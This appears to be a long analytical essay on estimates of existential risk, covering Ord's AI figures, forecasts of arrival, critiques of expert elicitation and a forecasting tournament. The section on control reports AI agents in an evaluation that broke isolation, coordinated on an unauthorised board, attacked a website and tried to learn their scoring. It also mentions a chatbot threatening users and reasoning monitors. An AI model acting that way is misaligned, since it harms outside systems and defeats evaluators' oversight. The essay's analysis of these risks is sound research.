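A 10% risk and a 2% risk are both high enough to justify serious work on AI safety, but the difference matters a lot to a funder choosing between AI and biology. Under Ord's rule of dividing resources in proportion to risk, AI gets 53% of the money at 10%. At 2% it gets only 18%, and engineered pandemics get the most, with 30%. The lower AI estimate also reduces the total risk from all dangers from 17.8% to 10.5%.

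### Ord's reassessment in 2024

In his February 2024 talk, Ord called the picture for AI mixed, mainly because language models had arrived. When he wrote the book, the most advanced systems had learned to win games such as Go by outmanoeuvring an opponent. They pursued a goal relentlessly and had no information about human values. Language models aren't agents unless someone makes them agents, so the scenario in his book no longer applied directly. The models had also been trained on about a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another. He thought the problem had shifted from teaching machines about ethics to making them care about it.

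He also suggested that language models might level off near human ability, because they learn from what humans have written. Further progress might then be slower, giving people more time to prepare. Such a plateau looks less likely now. Developers have since trained models on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming, where a system can learn from its own attempts instead of only copying people. In 2026 Ord was impressed by an AI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry posed by Paul Erdős.

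Competition between companies was the clearest bad news. Laboratories now needed so much computing power that they depended on the world's largest companies, which wanted products quickly. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened some of its users, including a journalist who had written about it. Ord didn't think the chatbot was seeking revenge, but he feared that competition would push laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop in an emergency. He weighed this against the new interest from governments, which by the end of 2023 had begun to hold summits on AI safety and set up institutes to study it.

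Most of these changes affect the 20%, the chance of losing control once the technology exists. Since 2024, forecasts have shifted the 50% much more clearly.

### Forecasts of arrival in 2026

By March 2026 Ord's own forecast was well above 50%. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from three years to a hundred, which leaves 10% on each side and so implies about a 90% chance of such AI within a century. AI of this kind is at least as worrying as AI "more intelligent than humanity", though the two descriptions aren't identical.

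Ord stressed how uncertain these dates are. He gave only about a one in five chance that such AI would arrive within five years. In July he told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that his median was still 2038. He argued that nobody knows how many more abilities machines must master after they pass the current tests. Computing power may also grow more slowly once companies finish moving existing chip production over to AI.

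Others expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. In November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means AI so capable that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The most confident of these forecasters had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

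Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. However, METR would not have been surprised by any rate of progress between 1.3 and three times the historical one. An AI that can do AI research may also still lack other abilities it would need to take control of the future.

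Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is a well-known advocate of later dates. Ord reported that Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

The disagreement matters less for Ord's figure than it seems, because he asked what would happen within a hundred years. Someone whose median date is 2045 gives a 50% chance of such AI by then, with 75 years left before 2120. If they put 80% on it arriving in those years if it hasn't come sooner, their total is 90%. Most of today's argument about dates is over whether such AI will take two years or twenty, and both fall within Ord's hundred years.

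A deliberate halt could still keep the probability down. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial slowdown. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He thinks moral pressure could help enforce it, as it has for human cloning, which most researchers don't want to attempt. His original estimates allowed for people's response to danger, so anyone who expects a lasting ban should use a lower chance of arrival.

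### Evidence on control in 2026

Much less evidence bears directly on the 20%, because nobody has yet had to control a machine more intelligent than humanity. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the current risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, their record is weak evidence that more capable models will be safe.

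An incident in July tested Fodor's doubts more directly. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. That is far from trying to rule the world, but it shows that language models can act as agents, break rules in pursuit of a goal and cooperate in large numbers. Fodor had thought the ability to cooperate was one of the main things a clever machine might lack.

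The incident was also the kind of warning that Carlsmith hoped would lead people to correct their mistakes. Ord worries that such warnings may stop coming if AI speeds up its own development. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he explains that if five years of progress happened in one, people could miss the smaller accidents they would have learned from. AI might also speed up work on new abilities more than work on safety. A model with hidden goals could build them into its successor, and the first company to automate its research could gain such a lead that its rivals would take greater risks to catch up.

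Ord doubts that this process will lead to a sudden explosion in intelligence. He also sees an unexpected advantage in the fact that today's systems do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which researchers can read for signs of deception. He wants companies to agree not to give this up for efficiency. This safeguard works only while the text reflects what the system is doing.

None of this clearly supports a number above or below 20%. The models contain far more information about human values than Ord expected in 2020, but they have also begun to behave in ways that he and others feared.

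### Recalculating the total

Suppose the chance of arrival is now 95% and the chance of losing control is still 20%. The risk from AI is then 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%, nearly twice Ord's figure. If the dangers are independent, the other rows of his table leave a 91.3% chance of avoiding every other catastrophe, so the total becomes

1 − (0.81 × 0.913) ≈ 26%

That is about one in four. Someone who accepts the 95% figure would have to lower the chance of losing control to about 10.5% to keep the risk from AI at 10%. The table shows how the result changes with both figures.

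| Chance of losing control | AI risk, 50% arrival | Total risk | AI risk, 95% arrival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 10.5% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 13.3% | 9.5% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 17.8% | 19% | 26.1% |
| 40% | 20% | 27.0% | 38% | 43.4% |

At 95%, the chance of arrival can hardly rise further, so nearly all the remaining disagreement is about control. Changing only the chance of losing control from 4% to 40% raises the total risk from about one in eight to more than two in five.

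It may also be wrong to raise the chance of arrival without changing the 20%. The 20% is an average over early and late arrivals, and an early arrival leaves less time to make the technology safe. Suppose the chance of losing control is 30% if the technology comes within 20 years and 10% if it comes later in the century. Someone who gives each period a 25% chance gets Ord's original 10%. If they now put 70% on the next 20 years and keep 25% for the rest of the century, the risk from AI is 23.5%, compared with 19% if the 20% is left unchanged, and the total risk is about 30%.

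Ord's estimates for the other risks might change too. He chose them when he thought there was only an even chance of a machine more intelligent than humanity. If such a machine is almost certain to arrive, he would need to revise his one in 30 for engineered pandemics, because the machine could help terrorists design a pathogen or help doctors produce a vaccine within days.

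## Objections to putting numbers on unprecedented catastrophes

Changing one input to Ord's figure for AI can raise his total from one in six to one in four. Some critics think governments should ignore figures this unstable. Others accept that somebody has to estimate the risks, but want better methods or different people making the estimates.

### Rating the methods

Beard and colleagues rated the methods behind the published estimates on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence available. Handling of uncertainty is whether a method measures doubt and helps people overcome bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether the results are credible and help people choose policies. Their informal ratings run from very low to high.

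| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
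| Bayesian networks (webs of linked probabilities) | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Surveys that give some experts more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

FHI's best-known figures come from methods with poor ratings. Ord's table is one person's judgement, the 2008 figures come from a simple survey, and the 2017 bioweapon estimates come from that survey and simple models. But the best-rated method, adapting a large scientific model, can be used only for hazards that scientists already simulate, such as climate change, and nobody has a comparable model of AI.

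Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Opinion is a normal source of evidence in many sciences, and Beard and colleagues object mainly to how carelessly people in this field use it. A few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who published estimates reported any such training. Many also failed to explain their reasoning, which would have taken little effort.

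The reviewers argue that concern for reputation discourages estimators from admitting doubt, which makes them seem less credible, and from showing every step, which makes them easier to prove wrong. The public also seems to accept a famous person's figure more readily than a group's. As a result, weak estimates stay in use after better ones appear. For example, existential risk researchers widely cite one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, though many volcanologists consider it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower.

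One easy improvement would be to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for confidence in that judgement. An earlier working paper by Rowe and Beard also recommended stating confidence. Ord could then have attached high confidence to his figure for exploding stars and low confidence to his figure for AI. Instead, his table gives every estimate the same margin of error, a factor of three.

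### Asking experts in a structured way

Beard and colleagues most wanted to see more structured elicitation. Their main example is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and FHI's 2008 workshop had also recommended. Experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds, and those with extreme answers must defend them. If one expert says 50% and the rest say 1%, the others at least find out whether that person has thought of something they missed. In a simple survey, the outlier hardly affects the median, and nobody learns the reason for it.

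In a newer variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants argue directly and don't have to reach a consensus. They submit their final estimates anonymously, and the organisers combine them.

David Manheim's unpublished interviews with infectious disease experts show how much the questioning can matter. When he asked about a natural disease that kills a billion people, the experts tended to reject the idea outright. He pointed out that other natural events could be that destructive and challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not. They then discussed what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one expert still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always stop it in time. A questionnaire would probably have recorded zeros or blanks. But an interviewer who argues in only one direction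 could talk experts into figures that are too high.

Delphi has other weaknesses. Whoever picks the panel largely determines the result, participants may give way to avoid conflict, and discussion sometimes pushes a group towards its most extreme view. Delphi also can't supply knowledge that the experts lack. In a structured study of future sea-level rise, the experts remained "exceedingly uncertain" about the main question. Beard and colleagues count this as a strength, since people who estimate existential risk usually sound too sure.

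They were less keen on giving more weight to experts with better records. Roger Cooke's version of this method first tests experts on questions with known answers, but no such questions exist about human extinction. Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, but nobody could collect winnings after extinction. One proposal is to trade something that would be valuable in a disaster, such as a place in a shelter.

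When the review appeared, nobody had used Delphi to put a probability on existential risk. The review described the AI surveys as a prime candidate for the method. The 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts covered AI, but the catastrophes it considered were far smaller than extinction.

### No reference class, no theory and no track record

Better questioning of experts helps little if they have nothing relevant to report. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that this is the case for extinction by AI. They think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that limits the open release of AI models, for instance, owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from them. Narayanan and Kapoor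 don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results. They consider three ways to justify a probability and find that all three fail for AI.

A forecaster can use a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events. Car insurers use accidents involving similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose. For AI risk, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these provides much evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

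The opposing view is that weak precedents are better than none. In the reply *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, compares AI with nuclear war. James Acton wrote that forecasting nuclear use today is about as hard as forecasting an American presidential election from the results before 1804, when the electoral system changed. He still thought it was worth attempting because it makes people ask which events would raise or lower the risk. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't make the resulting figure reliable.

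A forecaster can also use a theory. Scientists have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no similar theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't help predict whether people would keep control of the AI.

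That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's good record may not be enough reason to trust that judgement, because skill at one kind of question may not extend to another. For example, few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

They add that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, G's 1% minimum affects only about one forecast in 100 and barely changes the scores on those. If F and G forecast different sets of events, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead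 under the logarithmic rule, a standard measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

These enormous numbers depend on a badly designed test. Most of the events in it aren't rare, and luck affects the two forecasters separately because they answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Detecting a gross exaggeration would take even fewer. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If none does, the figures are probably too high. So researchers could test forecasters on rare events, but the example of the aliens would still apply, and a good score wouldn't prove much about AI.

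Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Their best forecast under the rule is the mean, about 5%, which is 500 times the lower possibility. This objection is weak, because the mean is also the right figure for making a decision. A person who may be facing a 10% danger can't plan as if it were 0.01%. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he similarly treated the risk from AI as a broad range and reported its average.

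A milder criticism is that Ord's figures may rank the dangers usefully even if their sizes are wrong. A data scientist takes this view in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a 2023 article from The Conversation. The article distinguishes calibration, whether events happen as often as the probabilities imply, from discrimination, whether the more likely events get the higher figures. Nobody can check Ord's calibration. The data scientist also disagrees with part of the ranking, and would place AI much lower than Ord does. Even a correct ranking would not be enough for Ord's purpose, because he wanted to divide money between dangers in proportion to their size.

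### Numbers or words

Anyone who gives up numbers still has to describe the danger in words. Ord published figures because a word like "serious" could mean almost anything. He pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that people take even a risk of about one in a million seriously when they put on a seat belt for a trip to the shops.

Experiments support him. Hickman cites one in which 23 NATO officers assigned very different probabilities to the same everyday phrases. But people also interpret numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. To them, an optimistic figure would be about a thousand times lower.

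A better argument for numbers is that people can check them against one another. Hickman unintentionally shows this with an example of someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a disruptive AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the existential risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the risk, which is ten times the starting figure, so the person's beliefs are inconsistent. Nobody could have found this mistake if Hickman had written only that the person was "not worried" but would become "more concerned" after an attack.

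Numbers also make it easier to see when opinion changes. Hickman reports that in December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February the figure was 70%, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example shows what tracking can do in good conditions, since the question was about the near future and there was plenty of daily news. But a change in the average estimate of AI risk might reflect only a change in mood, or in who is answering.

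### Who has to prove what

Many scientists would start by assuming that any extraordinary event is very unlikely, and ask the person who fears it for proof. Ord rejected this in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, arguing that a sceptical starting point is still a probability that the sceptic has to defend like any other. He thought demanding proof might serve a social purpose, such as protecting science from false alarms, but that a person deciding what to believe should try to be realistic.

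When evidence is weak, estimates depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose people learn something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who started at one in a million moves to about one in 100,000, while someone who started at 10% moves to 53%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of tens of thousands, even though they agree about the new evidence.

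Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, worried that without a sceptical starting point people would have endless things to fear, since they know least about dangers they haven't imagined. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone isn't enough reason to worry. He was worried about AI because of specific arguments, such as the comparison with humanity's own rise to power, and would have been much less concerned without them. He also accepted that someone with no idea what the technology will look like can't justify a figure as high as 90%.

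Ord and his critics are partly answering different questions. Ord was describing what one person should believe, though he allowed that scepticism might have a social use. Narayanan and Kapoor are asking what a government may impose on people who disagree, and a rule against acting on unproven fears makes more sense in that case. They acknowledge that forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but set this aside because people who want to restrict AI use high estimates to justify the restrictions, and so have to defend those estimates.

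But a government can't avoid the question by declining to act. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 1%:

0.1 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

A government that understands these terms and rejects the restriction purely because of its cost is acting as if the chance is below 1%, even if no official has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers replied that policies should also hold up if the risk is high. The reader also noted that they confidently predict that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

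Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which an overall probability doesn't show. With asteroids, one can estimate the danger if nobody acts and compare it with the danger if people build a defence. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A single figure such as one in ten gives little help in choosing between two specific laws, but a forecaster could estimate the risk under each and compare the results, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

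### Estimates that copy one another

Other people's similar estimates support Ord's AI figure less than they may seem to, because the estimates are not independent. FHI's first two surveys relied heavily on people who had attended conferences on catastrophe or advanced AI. Pamlin and Armstrong, Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Ord, and Carlsmith all later drew on earlier figures.

Shared influences greatly reduce what agreement is worth. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging them is then only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

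n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry only about as much information as 1.8 independent estimates. A thousand such estimates carry slightly less than two independent ones would. Nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of existential risk, but it could easily be high because most people in the field have read the same few books.

Narayanan and Kapoor think these shared errors probably make the figures too high. People often go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and that belief makes disaster easier to imagine. In AI safety circles, quoting a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasters who take up questions about extinction also tend to worry about it already.

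People can also anchor on published figures, adjusting them only slightly when they make their own estimates. The danger is greatest when organisers reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, which they do because nobody can wait a century for the result. Once the medians from one exercise are public, the easiest way to do well in the next is to stay close to them. The range of answers could then narrow without any new evidence, and outsiders might mistake this for a growing consensus.

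There is some evidence against strong anchoring. Fodor had read Ord's book and still arrived at a figure for AI risk 200 times lower than Ord's. Two people may also agree because they have both understood a good argument, and someone who ignores a colleague's estimate loses useful information. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether agreement comes from anchoring or from good arguments. Researchers could find out more by asking newcomers for an estimate before they read anyone else's, then asking again afterwards.

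### Who does the estimating

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, when they published *Democratising Risk* (2021), one of the broadest attacks on the field. They complain that a small and unusual group decides which dangers matter to all of humanity. Most of the researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and analytic moral philosophers dominate the top positions. Much of the money comes from technology billionaires. FHI had received funds from Elon Musk and more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy.

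Critics argue that value judgments affect the numbers through the definition of existential catastrophe. Whether humanity has lost its potential depends on what one thinks its potential is. Under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a success. Suppose two people both see a 3% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that humanity settles permanently into such a society. If only one of them counts that society as a catastrophe, that person would report an existential risk of 13% and the other would report 3%, even though they agree on how likely each outcome is.

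Ord tried to avoid this problem by leaving "potential" open. He hoped humanity would first make itself safe and then spend a long time reflecting on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell whether they are safe until they know which futures to avoid. They suggest separating the study of extinction, which nearly everyone wants to prevent, from debates about the ideal future. This is good advice for anyone publishing a probability, because extinction is a much clearer event. But an estimate of extinction alone would leave out outcomes such as a permanent world dictatorship, which most people would also want to prevent.

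Cremer and Kemp accept that risk estimates will always be partly subjective, but fear that a number such as one in six makes personal intuition look more scientific than it is. They also repeat one estimate imprecisely, listing Bostrom's 25% as a risk for the coming century although he didn't specify a period.

They propose a more varied field and assemblies of ordinary citizens who would debate its recommendations. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's finding that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a group of similar people who are individually better. In the 2024 edition of their paper, they add that the dominant approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to the risk. A wider range of estimators would probably reduce shared errors, but it wouldn't create evidence about superintelligent machines. Citizens are also better placed to decide which risks are acceptable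 than to estimate how large they are.

### What a list of hazards misses

Cremer and Kemp also think tables like Ord's rely on an outdated idea of risk. Disaster specialists distinguish the hazard from how exposed people are to it, how vulnerable they are, and whether their response makes matters worse. A volcanic eruption far too small to appear in Ord's table could do enormous harm if it hit critical infrastructure and the failures spread.

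Some critics object that scoring each hazard separately could easily miss dangerous combinations. Their best example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might look fairly safe on its own. But if a war or solar storm stopped it for years, the warming it had held back would arrive very quickly, while people were still dealing with the first disaster. These critics would therefore ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk.

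Ord partly answers this with his risk factors, since he estimated that war between great powers adds far more risk than the figure in the nuclear war row. Cremer and Kemp consider his version more moderate than Bostrom's, but they don't think anyone understands society well enough to separate direct risks from indirect ones. If they are right, their own question is even harder to answer than Ord's. A model that links hazards, weaknesses and responses needs a probability for every link, and most of those would also be guesses. It may be most useful for finding weak points that people can fix without knowing the total risk, such as a food system that depends on a few ports.

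The dangers of responding to a risk are harder to tabulate. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept, and Cremer and Kemp cite a study finding that natural disasters killed more people where leaders had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Governments could use a frightening probability of extinction to justify almost any measure. Bostrom, for example, has discussed worldwide surveillance as protection against dangerous inventions. If such a system became a permanent tyranny, that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

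Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom's argument that starts with a 1% chance of 10^54 future people. A measure that lowers existential risk by only one part in 10^20 would then save 10^32 lives on average, far more than any ordinary good deed could. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers that fail some test of plausibility. Ord's case doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities, because his largest estimates are between 3% and 10%, but that makes the quality of those estimates even more important.

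### Tractability and resilience

Even perfect probabilities would not be enough to decide where to spend money, because dangers may differ in tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given effort would solve. Four participants in a 2022 training programme questioned Ord's rule of funding each danger in proportion to its risk, and thought he had neglected tractability. Suppose $1 billion could remove 1% of the risk from engineered pandemics but only 0.1% of the risk from AI. On Ord's figures, spending it on pandemics would lower the risk by about 0.033 percentage points and spending it on AI by 0.01, although he considers AI three times as dangerous.

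The four couldn't agree whether unreliable probabilities are better than none. They suggested putting more effort into resilience, which means protecting things such as food, water, medicine, shelter and stored knowledge that people would need to survive and recover from almost any disaster. They compared this with banking before 2008, when banks that trusted their risk calculations collapsed in a crisis they hadn't predicted, while a bank with larger reserves could survive without predicting the cause.

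Resilience has the advantage of helping against unforeseen dangers, which are given a one in 30 chance in Ord's table. Stored food would be useful after an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or a pandemic. It would do little against a hostile machine more intelligent than humanity, which could look for the survivors and their stores.

The choice between resilience and work on specific dangers therefore still depends on the disputed numbers. Suppose a resilience programme could halve every risk in Ord's table except AI. If the dangers are independent, it would lower his total by 3.9 percentage points, while halving the AI risk alone would lower it by 4.6. If the risk from AI is 2% instead of 10%, the resilience programme would lower the total by 4.2 points and halving the AI risk would lower it by only 0.9.

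## Forecasting tournaments as a test of the estimates

Critics complained that nobody had questioned experts on existential risk in a structured way, and that no estimator had a relevant track record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and score predictions, ran a tournament to address both problems. Three months earlier, in the FHI technical report *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because results take decades and it is hard to find early events that show who is right about later ones.

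### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, existential risk in general and other subjects.

The experts were not a representative sample of their professions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts eight graduate students among the 14 biorisk experts. According to a reader's comment on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out,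 compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. FRI later put them into teams, where they could compare forecasts, argue and revise their own figures. Each team wrote a summary of the best case for its median, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement.

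FRI asked about two levels of disaster. A catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, which in 2022 meant about 800 million deaths. Extinction includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 people left. A permanent dystopia or an AI takeover that left most people alive would count as neither.

Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, FRI judged accuracy by reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. A forecaster could therefore give a probability of 10%, predict that most others would say 1%, and still win. This reduces the temptation to copy the crowd, but it rewards knowing other people's opinions, which may have little to do with understanding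 the risk.

People who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the superforecasters and 0.24% for the AI experts, of whom there were only five. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, warns against reading too much into this. The superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

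### The results beside the older estimates

The table compares the tournament's medians with those of the 2008 conference survey and with Ord's personal estimates.

| | Superforecasters, 2022 | Domain experts, 2022 | Conference survey, 2008 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction, or under 5,000 people left | Extinction, or under 5,000 people left | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
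| End date | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 | About 2120 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 19% | 16.7% |

The domain experts differ by row, with 29 for AI, 13 for nuclear risk and seven for biorisk. The pathogen figures are the weakest. FRI kept the pathogen questions out of the debates because its funders feared that participants might write down dangerous ideas. It asked them only in surveys before and after the tournament, and half of the biorisk experts did not answer the second survey.

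Adjusting for the different dates makes little difference. At a constant rate, the four totals would be 1.3%, 7.6%, 20.5% and 16.7% over a full century. The estimates also cover different events, which matters much more, especially for AI. Many forecasters argued that it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill all but 5,000 people, and that it would have little reason to try. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand. This is a good argument against AI causing extinction, but it doesn't apply to an AI that takes control and leaves those people alone. Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, so part of the gap between his 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may come from counting different events rather than from disagreement about the risk.

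Differences in definition can't explain why the nuclear experts' median estimate for nuclear war is more than five times Ord's, because his estimate covers a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, which should make it higher. The superforecasters' estimate was close to his.

Ord thought AI was 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought it was only about five times as dangerous. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural risks, though not on their absolute size, is therefore wrong for AI. Ord and the superforecasters also rank the risks differently. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at seven times the risk from engineered pathogens, while Ord put the risk from engineered pathogens at 33 times the risk from nuclear war.

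Like the 2008 medians, the superforecasters' figures don't add up to their total. Their figures for AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war sum to 0.46%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. FRI asked about the total separately, so the difference could come from other dangers, from rounding, or from the fact that the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for the total.

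The two groups were closer on what to do. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers between the risks, both gave AI the largest share of each. One group thought extinction by AI was eight times less likely than the other did, but it may still have considered AI the most neglected danger.

### Why months of argument changed so little

FRI had hoped that people with opposing views would persuade one another, or at least move closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayesian reasoning requires, but it is less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't be embarrassed by the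 result for decades.

The two groups' estimates of extinction risk from engineered pathogens diverged between the two surveys. The superforecasters' median fell by about a factor of ten, while the biorisk experts' rose slightly. But so few experts remained at the end that the change in their median may only reflect which experts stayed.

The format probably didn't help. People who argue through written comments, with long gaps between replies, may never find the assumption they disagree about. Several participants said in comments on the announcement that they had found the format slow and tiring. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question, and often waited more than a week for replies from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to find out why people disagreed.

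The disagreement over nuclear war shows what some of those assumptions were. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, participants disagreed about which past uses of nuclear weapons were relevant. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and others counted nothing, because neither attack came near to killing 10% of humanity. Those who started from zero sometimes used the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in *n* trials probably has a chance below 3/*n* per trial. For 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the limit is about 4% a year, which excludes almost nothing because it would allow a 95% chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

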